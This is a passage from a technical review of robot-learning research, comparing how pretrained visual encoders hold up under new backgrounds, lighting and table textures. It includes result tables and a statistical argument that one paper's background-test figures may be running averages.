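5. Average J over the validation photographs of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with hand-drawn outlines.

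If the object covers 400 pixels, the mask covers 500 and they share 300, then J = 300 / (400 + 500 − 300) = 0.5. A perfect mask scores 1, and one that doesn't overlap the object scores 0.

Across the ten transformers, a higher Jaccard index correlated strongly with higher average success in changed scenes. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the head receives the summary z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, where vᵢ is the information from patch i and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. Let β be the total weight on background patches. If a new tablecloth changes each background vᵢ by at most δ and leaves everything else alone, then z changes by at most βδ. This bound is a quarter as large for an encoder with a fifth of its attention on the background as for one with four fifths. In the earlier checked-cloth example, a small β keeps the texture feature z₁ from changing much, so it matters less that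 training left the weight on z₁ undetermined.

In real encoders, earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so a patch showing the object can also contain information about the table. The attention weights can also change with the scene. When Burns and colleagues placed a sugar box in the background, MVP's attention moved towards it. The encoders with the highest Jaccard index still kept the highest success rates as clutter increased, even though an encoder that is good at detecting objects could attend to the wrong one.

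Burns and colleagues compared the index with three more familiar predictors. Success in the training scenes was positively but loosely related to success in changed scenes, and it was badly misleading for the small MVP. ImageNet accuracy, measured by training a linear classifier on the frozen features, predicted little among transformers. This may be because a classifier can use the background (water helps to identify a boat), so high accuracy doesn't require features that exclude it. Later experiments with fine-tuned encoders, however, suggest that ImageNet accuracy is predictive.

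The third was shape bias, which researchers measure by showing a classifier pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counting how often it goes by shape. Among transformers, shape bias had little relationship with robustness. The ResNet version of DINO has a strong shape bias and the transformer version doesn't, yet the transformer was far more robust. Shape bias concerns which cue decides an object's name, and an encoder can use shape for that while its features still change with the tablecloth.

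The predictors weren't all compared on the same encoders. Five encoders had no ready-made ImageNet classifier, including the three masked autoencoders among the transformers. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy and shape bias therefore rest on seven transformers, and the correlation with the Jaccard index on ten. Shape bias did seem to predict robustness among ResNets, but only three ResNets had the necessary classifiers. Burns and colleagues calculated the main correlations from the average over all ten changes, so they support the Jaccard index as a predictor of robustness to visual changes in general but don't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

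### A screwdriver under different light

Burns and colleagues checked the result on a physical robot, ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop system with four cameras. They trained policies on 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver, starting from either MVP or a MoCo v3 transformer of the same size, which had the higher segmentation score. The MoCo policy succeeded in four of its ten rollouts, and the MVP policy in none of its ten. The MVP policy failed to find the screwdriver, while the MoCo policy found it reliably but often missed the right place to grip.

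The result agrees with the simulations, but it is weak evidence about backgrounds because the test moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light, but did not change the table or the surroundings. There is also no success rate for the training conditions, so MVP might have been worse at the task even without these changes. Ten rollouts per encoder is also a small sample. If the encoders were equally good and four of the 20 rollouts succeeded, all four would belong to the same encoder about 9% of the time. The encoders may not have stayed frozen either, because Burns and colleagues describe the pretrained weights as an initialisation and otherwise followed the standard training procedure for the policy.

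### The same patches, summarised differently

If robustness depends on separating objects from their surroundings, building that separation into the encoder should help. Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, tested this with encoders that divide an image into "slots", vectors that are each meant to describe one object or region. Each image patch's weights across the slots add up to 1, so a patch with most of its weight on the mug's slot contributes little to the table's slot.

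One of these encoders, DINOSAUR, adds a layer with ten slots on top of DINOv2. Comparing the two is informative because both start from the same kind of patch features, which the DINOv2 policy receives as a single summary vector and the DINOSAUR policy receives as slots. Chapin and colleagues froze all the encoders, trained transformer-based policies on 50 demonstrations for each of ten Meta-World tasks, and ran 50 rollouts per task with each of three seeds. Their texture test changes the table's texture, so it is a background shift, and they report it separately from lighting and added objects.

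| Encoder | Training scenes | New table texture | New lighting | Added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76% | 0.1% | 22% | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 71% | 3% | 39% | 11% |
| Theia | 75% | 28% | 48% | 65% |
| DINOSAUR | 73% | 48% | 71% | 21% |
| DINOSAUR with slots trained on robot video | 76% | 36% | 65% | 46% |

In the training scenes, these encoders were within eight points of each other. On new tables, DINOv2 kept 4% of its successes and DINOSAUR kept 66%. The comparison shows that DINOv2's patches contained enough information to do the task on an unfamiliar table, and that the policy lost access to it somewhere between the patches and the head. It doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of slots, because the slot layer was trained separately on everyday photographs and passes on ten vectors instead of one.

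Textures need their own column in the table because averages can hide differences between encoders. Theia, an encoder trained to imitate several others, averages 47% over the three kinds of change, and DINOSAUR averages 46%, but Theia did much better than DINOSAUR with added objects and much worse with new tables. Training DINOSAUR's slots on robot video instead of photographs made its results more like Theia's, with more success among added objects and less on new tables. Slots can fail in clutter when one of them captures two things. Chapin and colleagues show a slot for a hammer that also captured a brown box.

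They repeated the experiment on a cheap physical arm with five household tasks, 30 demonstrations per task and ten rollouts per task. The leading encoder, a video version of DINOSAUR with slots trained on robot video, succeeded in 72% of rollouts on the original table and 50% on new ones. DINOv2 fell from 22% to 0%. Both lost 22 percentage points, which was under a third of the video encoder's successes but all of DINOv2's. Theia kept the largest share of its successes, 88%, falling from 32% to 28%. That four-point drop is smaller than the video encoder's, although Chapin and colleagues credit the video encoder with the smallest drops under new textures and lighting. The video encoder did have the highest success rate on the new tables. The plain ResNet-50, which had almost no successes on new tables in simulation, succeeded in 22% of rollouts on the real ones, down from 50% on the original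 table.

In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) summarised the patches differently and reached a similar conclusion. They tested 14 frozen encoders, seven ResNets and seven transformers, on ten Meta-World tasks with 25 demonstrations each. They changed the tabletop, using 30 textures, and separately changed the brightness, position and direction of the lights. The tabletop test is a true background shift, and a large one, because the table fills much of the image.

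Their remedy is a small attention layer between the encoder and the head. It forms a weighted sum of patches, like the summary in the calculation above, with weights

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where kᵢ is a vector computed from patch i, d is its length, and q is a "query" vector that sets what the layer attends to. Pretraining fixes the query inside a frozen encoder. In the new layer, q is trainable and learns from the demonstrations along with the head, while the encoder stays frozen. The weights must add up to 1, so any weight on the table is weight taken away from the object. That gives training a reason to ignore the table even when the table never changes, which a plain head on a fixed summary lacks.

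The layer raised average success in the training scenes only slightly, from 63.1% to 66.4%. In changed scenes it helped on nearly every task, and on some it roughly tripled the success rate. The exception was opening a drawer, which is easy and involves a large object. To check whether extra capacity alone explained the gain, Tsagkas and colleagues added layers to the ordinary head until it had as many trainable weights, but it did not become as robust. Two other established ways of pooling patches, tested with VC-1, a masked autoencoder for robots, also did clearly worse in changed scenes.

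These results partly fit Burns and colleagues' findings but also complicate them. R3M declined more sharply than before, from the highest average success rate of the 14 encoders in the training scenes to the lowest in the changed ones. But VC-1, whose pretraining also included the Ego4D video used for R3M, came first in the changed scenes. The encoders that gained most from the new layer, including VC-1, were trained by filling in hidden patches. CLIP and an ImageNet classifier, both trained mainly to describe a picture as a whole, gained nothing from it. MVP was also trained by filling in hidden patches, so its collapse may have had more to do with the summary that the head received than with what its patches contain.

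Tsagkas and colleagues also noticed that it was hard to predict a texture's difficulty from its appearance. Policies sometimes failed on tables that looked like the original and sometimes succeeded on tables with bold patterns.

In the real-robot test, an arm learned from 20 demonstrations to push a cube into a marked outline, with DINO as the encoder. In the original scene, the policy succeeded in four of five trials both with and without the attention layer. With toys and groceries nearby, different lighting or an object on top of the cube, the ordinary policy failed all eight trials and the policy with the attention layer succeeded in all eight. That is a large difference even for a small test, but the test changed only the clutter, the lighting and the cube itself, and kept the same table.

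### Predicting success and predicting robustness

Burns and colleagues offered segmentation as a way to predict robustness. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) asked whether it predicts how well a policy works in the first place. They compared it with their own measure, which is based on how much of a scene's physical state can be recovered from an encoder's features.

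A simulator knows this state exactly. Dong and colleagues trained simple linear layers to predict it from the features: each object's position, orientation, size and material, the robot's joint angles, the pose of its gripper, and the lighting. Let r(m, a) be encoder m's accuracy on quantity a. For each quantity they rescaled the accuracies so that the best encoder gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then averaged over all the quantities in the set 𝒜:

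S(m) = (1/|𝒜|) Σₐ [r(m, a) − minₘ r(m, a)] / [maxₘ r(m, a) − minₘ r(m, a)].

They calculated this score for nine encoders, trained a policy on each with 50 demonstrations per task, and correlated the scores with success rates in four sets of simulated tasks. The correlation averaged 0.75 and was never below 0.69. For segmentation, the correlation averaged −0.04. It was −0.27 in Meta-World, 0.53 in the household simulator RoboCasa, and −0.48 and 0.05 in two sets of tasks from SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups. The correlations for ImageNet accuracy and shape bias also averaged close to zero.

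This weakens the case for segmentation as a general guide to choosing an encoder, but it doesn't contradict the original claim. Burns and colleagues correlated the Jaccard index with success after a visual change, whereas Dong and colleagues ran no dedicated test of new backgrounds. RoboCasa is the only simulator in which Dong and colleagues describe a significant difference between training and test scenes. Segmentation also did best there, but they attribute that result to the need to locate objects precisely. Burns and colleagues also made their claim only about transformers, while the nine encoders here include two ResNets and an image generator.

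An encoder gets a higher state score if its features reveal a scene's lighting and materials, which a robust policy should ignore. These parts of the score seem to contribute little, however. When Dong and colleagues left out lighting, the correlation in RoboCasa stayed at 0.76, and when they left out materials, it rose slightly to 0.78. An encoder can also represent the colour of a lamp without harming the policy, provided the head can separate it from the position of a mug.

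For a real-world check, the researchers trained policies with five of the encoders on a physical arm, using 100 demonstrations and 100 rollouts for each of two tasks. The state scores from simulation correlated strongly with real success. But they chose a table covering to resemble the simulated one, so the experiment made the background more familiar instead of less.

### An encoder trained on hand movements

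The weak results of R3M and MVP could mean that video of people handling objects is unsuitable for training a robust encoder, or that these encoders learned the wrong things from it. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) favour the second explanation in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*. Their encoder, CAIP, starts from the weights of SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned web images, and continues training on about 32,000 hours of first-person video and 88 hours of robot data. For each frame, the training data include the movements of 42 points on the two hands over roughly the next two seconds. Training pulls the features of a frame and its instruction towards the features of the movement that followed, and pushes them away from those of other movements. This is meant to make the encoder keep what helps to predict a movement and drop the rest.

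Researchers tested frozen encoders on a two-armed robot with human-like hands, training a policy from scratch on up to 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks. CAIP averaged 76%, against 43% for SigLIP 2, 42% for both MVP and DINOv2, and 17% for R3M. They then tested CAIP, MVP and the image encoder of Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, on three of the tasks with the scene changed. They added a lamp, dimmed the lights, or put a red book and a toy tower in the workspace.

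| Encoder | Original scene | Extra lamp | Dimmed light | Two added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| MVP | 52% | 6% | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36% | 22% | 24% | 28% |

MVP collapsed again, this time on different hardware and with a much larger policy than the two-layer heads used in 2023. CAIP's results suggest that training on first-person video does not necessarily produce fragile features, but CAIP trained on far more of it than MVP did and started from a strong encoder.

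Whether CAIP is the most robust of the three encoders depends on the measure. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that it had the highest success rate in every changed scene. But Qwen3.5's encoder lost fewer points in all three scenes, and it kept a larger share of its original score in dim light (67%, against 53% for CAIP) and with added objects (79% against 65%). Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the difference in shares but argue that a policy with few successes has less room to fall.

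Sharma and colleagues call their single-task figures success rates, and each comes from 12 trials. But some are values such as 2.08%, which is a quarter of one success in 12 trials. At least some tasks must therefore have awarded partial credit, so these averages mix success rates with progress scores and can't be compared directly with the all-or-nothing results of Burns and colleagues. The trials also don't show how CAIP would perform with a new tablecloth, since the table and the room stayed the same throughout.

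## A robot hand scored by return in new scenes

VC-1 had the highest success rate in changed scenes when Tsagkas and colleagues tested it, but it did much worse in an earlier background test on a simulated robot hand. *H-InDex* (Ze, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares VC-1 with an encoder, also called H-InDex, built from a model of human hands. Ze and colleagues trained policies with each encoder to lift a can to a target, then ran them in front of nine new backgrounds. The fall in scores from one scene to the next is oddly smooth, and the arithmetic behind it suggests that the policies almost never succeeded in the new scenes.

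### Two encoders for one hand

*Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) introduced VC-1 as a candidate for a general-purpose robot encoder. VC-1 is a masked autoencoder trained on 5.6 million images drawn from ImageNet and over 4,000 hours of first-person video. It beat the best earlier encoder by 1.2% on average across 17 tasks, from walking to indoor navigation, though other encoders did better on some of them. Ze and colleagues used a smaller version with 86 million parameters.

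H-InDex's own encoder is a ResNet-50 from FrankMocap, a system that estimates the 3D pose of human hands from images. 0.18% of its weights were adjusted using videos of 50 demonstrations of the robot's task. H-InDex also has a stage that lets some of the encoder's internal statistics drift during reinforcement learning, but the drift was set to zero for the can task, so the encoder stayed frozen while the policy learned. With either encoder, the policy first learned to imitate 25 demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning.

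The task comes from *DexMV* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2021). A hand with 30 motors picks an object off a table and carries it to a target in the air. Qin and colleagues count an episode as a success if the object ends within 0.1 units (about 10 cm) of the target. The simulator draws new positions for the object and the target in every episode.

### What a success earns

Qin and colleagues describe the reward only in outline: it rises as the hand nears the object, as the hand nears the target, and as the object nears the target. They modelled the task on an older one in which the same hand moves a ball, and the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Relocate* documentation gives that task's exact numbers. If the can task uses the same ones, each time step earns roughly the following:

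| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Can on the table | −0.1 × the distance in metres from palm to can |
| Can lifted, far from the target | Just under 1 |
| Can within 10 cm of the target | About 11 |
| Can within 5 cm of the target | About 31 |

The last row assumes that the bonuses for 10 cm and 5 cm are added together. They probably are, because the average return in the training scene was above 2,200. With only the larger bonus, the return from a 100-step episode could not exceed 2,100.

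A hand that brings the can to the target after 28 steps and holds it there gets a return of about 2,232 (72 remaining steps × 31 per step). A hand that never lifts the can gets a return slightly below zero, such as −3 if the palm stays 30 cm away throughout. Lifting the can without bringing it near the target yields less than 100. Return therefore depends almost entirely on how long the can stays at the target.

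Ze and colleagues preferred return over success rate because return also reflects speed. In a hammering task, policies with either encoder succeeded nearly every time but earned noticeably different returns. But a middling average return is ambiguous. An average of 775 could mean that the hand reaches the target in every episode but is there only for the last 25 steps, or that it succeeds quickly in a third of episodes and fails in the rest.

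### Nine new backgrounds

Ze and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds and ran 20 episodes per seed in the background test. Their main comparison uses returns, but an appendix also gives success rates. The table shows means and standard deviations. The training-scene success rates come from their main experiments, so they may be from different episodes than the returns beside them.

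| Scene | VC-1 return | VC-1 success (%) | H-InDex return | H-InDex success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2391.74 ± 602.83 | 88 ± 21 | 2240.37 ± 85.45 | 94 ± 5 |
| 1 | 896.28 ± 1006.55 | 38 ± 43 | 915.95 ± 922.65 | 48 ± 48 |
| 2 | 603.26 ± 920.48 | 26 ± 39 | 771.28 ± 793.51 | 32 ± 46 |
| 3 | 451.36 ± 839.45 | 19 ± 36 | 578.42 ± 764.09 | 24 ± 42 |
| 4 | 360.21 ± 772.64 | 15 ± 33 | 472.66 ± 715.03 | 19 ± 39 |
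| 5 | 300.02 ± 718.05 | 13 ± 31 | 393.32 ± 676.41 | 16 ± 36 |
| 6 | 256.80 ± 673.16 | 11 ± 29 | 340.07 ± 639.68 | 14 ± 34 |
| 7 | 224.21 ± 635.56 | 10 ± 27 | 298.20 ± 608.54 | 12 ± 32 |
| 8 | 226.59 ± 610.58 | 10 ± 26 | 265.82 ± 581.03 | 11 ± 30 |
| 9 | 214.30 ± 581.76 | 9 ± 25 | 239.60 ± 556.80 | 10 ± 29 |

Over the nine new scenes, H-InDex averages a return of 475 and a success rate of 20.7%, compared with 393 and 16.8% for VC-1. Ze and colleagues conclude that H-InDex performs better when the background changes, and note that performance drops in every scene.

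### When the standard deviation exceeds the mean

In every new scene, the standard deviation of the return is larger than the mean, as in "896 ± 1007". Returns in this task hardly go below zero, so most of the values must be well below the mean, with a few far above it.

The simplest such mixture has two outcomes. Suppose a share p of the values equal R and the rest are zero. The mean is then m = pR and the standard deviation is s = R√(p(1 − p)), which exceeds the mean whenever p is below one half. Solving for the two unknowns gives

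p = m² / (m² + s²) and R = (m² + s²) / m.

For VC-1, the share of good results, p, falls from 44% in scene 1 to 11% in scene 7. The size of a good result, R, is 2,027 in scene 1 and 2,026 in scene 7, and it stays between 2,000 and 2,030 in the scenes between. These values are close to what a prompt success earns, so the hand isn't getting slower or clumsier as the scene number rises.

It is less clear what the standard deviations measure, but each row must summarize more than three numbers, each an average over several episodes. If the numbers were the success rates of three seeds, a mean of 10% would allow a standard deviation of at most 14 points, or 17 with the usual correction for small samples, when one seed scores 30% and the others zero. The table has 29 for H-InDex in scene 9. If the numbers were the results of 60 single episodes, a success rate of 38% would give a standard deviation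 of 49 points, but the table has 43 for VC-1 in scene 1.

### The table as a running average

The order of the scenes is also strange, because H-InDex's return falls at every step from scene 1 to scene 9 and VC-1's falls at every step but one. Nine unrelated backgrounds would rarely happen to be in order of difficulty. If Ze and colleagues sorted them, that would explain the order but not why the returns fall at such a regular rate. VC-1's return is close to one half of 1,800 in scene 1, one third in scene 2, one quarter in scene 3, and so on.

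A running average would produce this pattern. Suppose a script adds each scene's results to a single list, starting with the training scene, and never clears the list. Let x₀ be the average return in the training scene and xₖ the average in new scene k. The script would report

mₖ = (x₀ + x₁ + … + xₖ) / (k + 1)

for scene k. If the policy earns nothing in any new scene, this is x₀/(k + 1), which declines smoothly even though performance collapsed at the first change of background. Ze and colleagues present each row as the result for one scene and never mention such a calculation, so the explanation is an inference from their published figures.

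If the new scenes add nothing to the total return, multiplying each mean m by k + 1 should give the same total each time. The sum of the squared returns should also stay constant. It equals (k + 1)(m² + s²), where s is the standard deviation, because m² + s² is the average of the squared returns. This second test is stricter because positive and negative returns can't cancel out once they are squared.

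| Scene k | VC-1: (k + 1) × m | VC-1: (k + 1) × (m² + s²), millions | H-InDex: (k + 1) × m | H-InDex: (k + 1) × (m² + s²), millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,793 | 3.633 | 1,832 | 3.380 |
| 2 | 1,810 | 3.634 | 2,314 | 3.674 |
| 3 | 1,805 | 3.634 | 2,314 | 3.674 |
| 4 | 1,801 | 3.634 | 2,363 | 3.673 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 3.634 | 2,360 | 3.673 |
| 6 | 1,798 | 3.634 | 2,380 | 3.674 |
| 7 | 1,794 | 3.634 | 2,386 | 3.674 |
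| 8 | 2,039 | 3.817 | 2,392 | 3.674 |
| 9 | 2,143 | 3.844 | 2,396 | 3.674 |

For VC-1, the sum of the squares varies by about 0.02% across the first seven scenes. Separate tests on seven backgrounds seem very unlikely to produce such similar sums.

The changes in the total from row to row are also consistent with it being a return. For VC-1, the totals are −4, −4, −1, −3 and −4 in scenes 3 to 7. A hand that never lifts the can loses 0.1 points per metre between its palm and the can at each of 100 steps, so it would get these returns if its palm stayed between 10 and 45 cm from the can.

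The success rates fit even better. If H-InDex's three seeds succeeded in 95%, 95% and 100% of episodes in the training scene and in none elsewhere, the means and standard deviations of a running list of these rates match all nine reported success rates and all nine reported standard deviations to the nearest percentage point. For VC-1, training-scene rates of 40%, 90% and 100% followed by zeros reproduce the reported success rates and standard deviations up to scene 7.

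VC-1's totals then rise. If the totals are running averages, the increase in scene 8 implies a return of about 246 there, roughly an eighth of what a success earns. The reported success rates independently imply that VC-1 succeeded in 10% to 17% of episodes in that scene. The implied return in scene 9 is 104. A running average can therefore explain the one place where VC-1's decline stops, because the policy had a few successes in scene 8.

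### Where the figures don't fit

The training row is the biggest problem. If the same list began with that row, VC-1's average there should be about 1,800 and H-InDex's about 1,830, but the table has 2,391.74 and 2,240.37. Ze and colleagues may have taken this row from a different evaluation, but they don't say so.

The jump in H-InDex's total return at scene 2 implies an average return of 482 there, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of zero, because a hand can't earn that much without holding the can near the target for a while. In scene 4, the total return rises by 50 while the total of the squared returns falls slightly. An average return of 50 should have raised the total of the squares by at least 2,500, so at least one of the figures around that row must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

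The code that Ze and colleagues released doesn't settle whether the reported results are running averages. Its instructions explain how to adapt the encoder and train the policies, but they include no command for the background test. The evidence for a running average is very strong for VC-1's results and H-InDex's success rates, but weaker for H-InDex's returns.

### What happens to the comparison

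If the rows are running averages, the reported lead of H-InDex over VC-1 comes mostly from the training scene. A policy that always succeeded in the training scene and never in a new one would have running averages falling from 50% to 33%, 25% and eventually 10%, with a mean of 21.4%. Based on the list, H-InDex succeeded about 97% of the time in the training scene, and 21.4% of that is 20.7%, exactly its reported average for the new scenes. VC-1's average is lower because one of its seeds did badly in the training scene.

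By success rate, VC-1 would then be the only one of the two to succeed at all in a new scene, with six to ten successes in the 60 episodes of scene 8. Both policies would have gone from succeeding in most episodes to failing in nearly all of them, and VC-1's few successes would be very weak evidence that it handles new backgrounds better.

Mean return made this collapse easy to miss. Readers could take a drop from 2,240 to 771 to mean that the hand still does a third of its job or, if they know that return rewards speed, that the new background only slowed it down. Switching to success rate would not have helped, because the reported success rates decline just as smoothly. A separate count of successes for each scene would have revealed the collapse, such as 58 out of 60 on the original background and 0 out of 60 on each new one.

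Later work on robot hands and humanoids has relied more on success rates, but it still sometimes combines different test conditions. *UniJEPA* (2025) tests a physical arm with a dexterous hand and groups new background colours with unfamiliar objects as "unseen", so the effect of the background alone is unclear. *SUGARv2* (2026) tests humanoid policies with new backgrounds and new objects, separately and then together, keeping object positions and success criteria the same. Success rates average 91% over five tasks in the original setting, and they fall but remain high in these tests.

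## A new table texture for policies that learn a world model

The robot-hand policies improved by acting in a simulator. Model-based reinforcement learning also uses such experience to train a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and the policy can then practise on those predictions. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that pretrained encoders gave such policies no advantage, even in unfamiliar scenes. Jones and colleagues repeated part of that experiment and added a darker table. On the original table, policies whose encoder had learned from scratch achieved the highest return. On the darker table, those policies did worse than random movement, while policies with frozen or partly fine-tuned encoders kept a high return.

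### How DreamerV3 learns

Jones and colleagues used DreamerV3, one of the two algorithms in the earlier study. It works as follows:

1. The encoder turns each camera image into features, which DreamerV3 compresses into a short code z.
2. A recurrent network keeps a memory h of the episode so far. Together, h and z form the state.
3. The dynamics model takes the state and an action and predicts the next code. When the next image arrives, the encoder produces the actual code, and training reduces the difference between the two. Other networks learn to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the state.
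4. The policy trains on imagined rollouts. The dynamics model predicts a sequence of codes without any images, and the reward predictor scores them. A network called the critic estimates the return to expect from each state, and the policy learns to choose actions that increase it.

When the trained policy runs, it acts on states built from real images. A new tabletop affects the policy through the code for each image, and because the code also feeds the memory, an error at one step can carry over to the next. Training on imagined rollouts does little to prepare the policy for this, since the world model learned its codes from scenes with the original table.

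### Seven encoders and two shifts

The standard DreamerV3 encoder is a small convolutional network with about five million weights, trained from scratch with the rest of the algorithm. Jones and colleagues compared it with DINOv2 (21 million weights) and CLIP (88 million). They tried each pretrained encoder frozen, partly fine-tuned (the last quarter of its layers) and fully fine-tuned, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The fine-tuned layers had a tenth of the learning rate of the other networks, to limit how far their weights moved from the pretrained values.

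In the ManiSkill simulator, an arm with a wrist camera picks up a household object and carries it to a position marked by a green sphere. Each of the seven configurations trained with three random seeds for a million steps, and each trained policy ran 200 episodes per condition.

The easy shift uses objects that the policy never saw in training and places them just outside the training area. That area is a square about 17.9 cm wide inside a 20 cm square, so the new positions lie in a ring about a centimetre wide. The hard shift makes the same changes and also uses the darker table. It changes more than the background, but comparing it with the easy shift shows roughly how much effect the table has.

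### A drop of more than 100%

Jones and colleagues report normalised returns. If Gₐ is a policy's average return, Gᵣ the average return of a policy that moves at random, and Gₘ the highest return possible in theory, then

G_norm = (Gₐ − Gᵣ) / (Gₘ − Gᵣ).

Random movement scores 0 and a perfect policy scores 1. This scale removes one problem with comparing raw returns. In episodes of fixed length, adding a point to every step no longer changes retention, because the random policy gains the same amount.

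The relative drop is the fall in normalised return divided by its value in the training scene. The theoretical maximum cancels out, which leaves

drop = (G_train − G_shift) / (G_train − Gᵣ).

Suppose random movement earns 10 points and a trained policy earns 110. If a new table reduces the trained policy to 10 points, the drop is 100%, because the policy has lost its entire advantage over random movement. A drop of 106% means it earns only 4 points. This can happen if the reward gives some credit for keeping the gripper near the object. An arm that moves at random stays in the area and collects a little of that credit, while one that turns away collects less.

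### Results on the darker table

In the training scene, the from-scratch encoder had the highest average return, followed by the two fully fine-tuned pretrained encoders. The more of a pretrained encoder Jones and colleagues fine-tuned, the better it did in that scene. Under the easy shift, returns fell by only 4.7% on average across all seven configurations, and the pretrained encoders still trailed the from-scratch one.

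With the darker table, the order reversed. The from-scratch policy's return fell by 106%, and the fully fine-tuned policies also did worse than random. All of these policies tended to turn the wrist-mounted camera away from the table, which also turned the gripper away and left the object out of view. Policies with frozen or partly fine-tuned encoders kept a high return, and partly fine-tuned DINOv2 had the smallest drop, 28%.

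Since the new objects and positions reduced performance so little by themselves, most of the collapse must come from the table, or from the table in combination with them. But the test used only one new table, and Tsagkas and colleagues found that a texture's difficulty is hard to guess from its appearance. Another wood might have caused a smaller drop, or made the frozen encoders collapse too.

Results from a second task make it less likely that the particular texture explains everything. Jones and colleagues also trained policies to drive on a simulated highway in clear weather and tested them in fog, rain and darkness. The policy trained from scratch lost 79% of its return in the milder conditions and 87% in the harsher ones, while the policy with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%. Policies with fully fine-tuned encoders did fairly well in the milder conditions but collapsed in the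 harsher ones.

### What full fine-tuning destroys

To look for the cause, Jones and colleagues plotted the codes z from the original scenes and from the hard shift using UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map and tries to keep similar items close together. The two sets formed clearly separate clusters when the encoder was trained from scratch but largely overlapped when it was frozen. More fine-tuning moved them further apart, although they still overlapped considerably when the encoder was partly fine-tuned. Separate clusters mean that the policy receives states unlike any it trained on, even when the object is in a familiar kind of place.

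They then measured catastrophic forgetting in the pretrained encoders, which is the loss of earlier abilities as a network trains on something new. They took 20,000 ImageNet photographs, used four fifths of them as labelled examples, and classified each of the rest by the labels of the five examples with the most similar features. Partly fine-tuned encoders were significantly less accurate than frozen ones, and fully fine-tuned encoders were significantly less accurate again, performing very poorly. A million training steps over one light wooden table had largely erased what these encoders had learned about varied photographs.

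Attention maps for the original table show that the frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of CLIP all attended to the green sphere and to the object, a power drill. On the darker table, with a fork as the object, all three still attended to the sphere, but only the frozen and partly fine-tuned versions attended strongly to the fork. The fully fine-tuned version spread its attention more widely and put more of it on the table. Jones and colleagues suspect that this encoder had learned to use details of the table's texture as cues for the task, and that the policy's attention shifted once those cues were gone.

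If so, the failure goes beyond the earlier toy example, where training on one table left the weight on texture undetermined. When a camera moves with the arm, wood grain could help show where the arm is pointing, and training would then increase the weight on texture. Attention maps for a few images can't confirm this, and there are no such maps for the from-scratch encoder, which also led the policy to look away.

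### Which measurements predicted robustness

Jones and colleagues correlated three measurements with return under the hardest shift in each task. Two of the measurements gave quite different results from those Burns and colleagues obtained with frozen transformers. The Jaccard index again measures how well attention outlines objects.

| Measurement | Darker table | Driving, harshest conditions | Frozen transformers (Burns and colleagues) |
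|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.81 | 0.80 | Strong positive correlation |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.86 | 0.92 | Poor predictor |
| Performance in training scenes | −0.50 | −0.22 | Positive, with large exceptions |

The findings on ImageNet accuracy disagree because the studies compared different sets of encoders. Burns and colleagues compared encoders with different pretraining and left them unchanged, while Jones and colleagues compared two encoders at different stages of damage from fine-tuning. Among the latter models, low ImageNet accuracy or a low Jaccard index mostly indicates that fine-tuning has erased something. Their correlations support checking a fine-tuned encoder for forgetting, but offer little guidance on which pretrained encoder to choose.

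Even when the two measurements are used to check for forgetting, a drop in both can accompany a higher return. Partial fine-tuning lowered both, yet in three of four comparisons (two encoders, two tasks) the partly fine-tuned encoder had a higher return under the hardest shift than the frozen one. The exception was DINOv2 in the driving task. Jones and colleagues attribute the higher returns to a trade-off in which the encoder loses some of its general knowledge but adapts enough for the world model to predict rewards better.

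The negative correlation with training performance suggests that return in the training scene is a poor basis for choosing an encoder. On the tabletop, that criterion would have selected the worst encoder for a new table. However, the first two rows rest on only six points, one for each pretrained configuration. With six points, a correlation of 0.81 is borderline at the usual 5% significance level, and −0.50 is well short of it.

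### Why an earlier study found no benefit

Schneider and colleagues had run a much larger comparison. They tested a wide range of frozen pretrained encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, R3M, VIP and VC-1, on ten tasks with DreamerV3, and a smaller set with TD-MPC2, which plans with its world model and doesn't reconstruct images. Encoders trained from scratch learned at least as quickly as the pretrained ones in most cases and had higher returns under visual shift. Even encoders pretrained on images from the task itself did worse than those trained from scratch.

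They attribute this to reward prediction. On a pendulum task, world models with pretrained encoders predicted the next state about as accurately as the others but were worse at predicting the reward. Across models, larger reward errors went with lower task performance (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state were only weakly correlated with it (−0.22). Pretraining on photographs doesn't train an encoder to keep the details that determine a reward. Cloned policies, for which pretrained encoders had looked so useful, don't need to predict rewards.

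Schneider and colleagues divided the possible colours, sizes and object arrangements into two sets, trained on 80% and tested on the other 20%. They changed the background colour in the control tasks, but the policies had trained with many background colours, so an encoder trained from scratch could learn to ignore it. They did not change the table in the manipulation tasks.

In the easy shift of Jones and colleagues, which follows the same design, pretrained encoders also do worse than encoders trained from scratch. The order reverses only in the hard shift, which changes something that never varied in training. Fine-tuning can't account for the reversal, because the frozen encoders also coped with the new table. The two studies also agree on learning speed, where Jones and colleagues found no significant differences between any of their encoders. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about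 which test matters. If a team can vary the tabletop during training, an encoder trained from scratch may be enough, but pretraining is worthwhile when the robot meets a kind of change that training didn't include.

### Repainted houses

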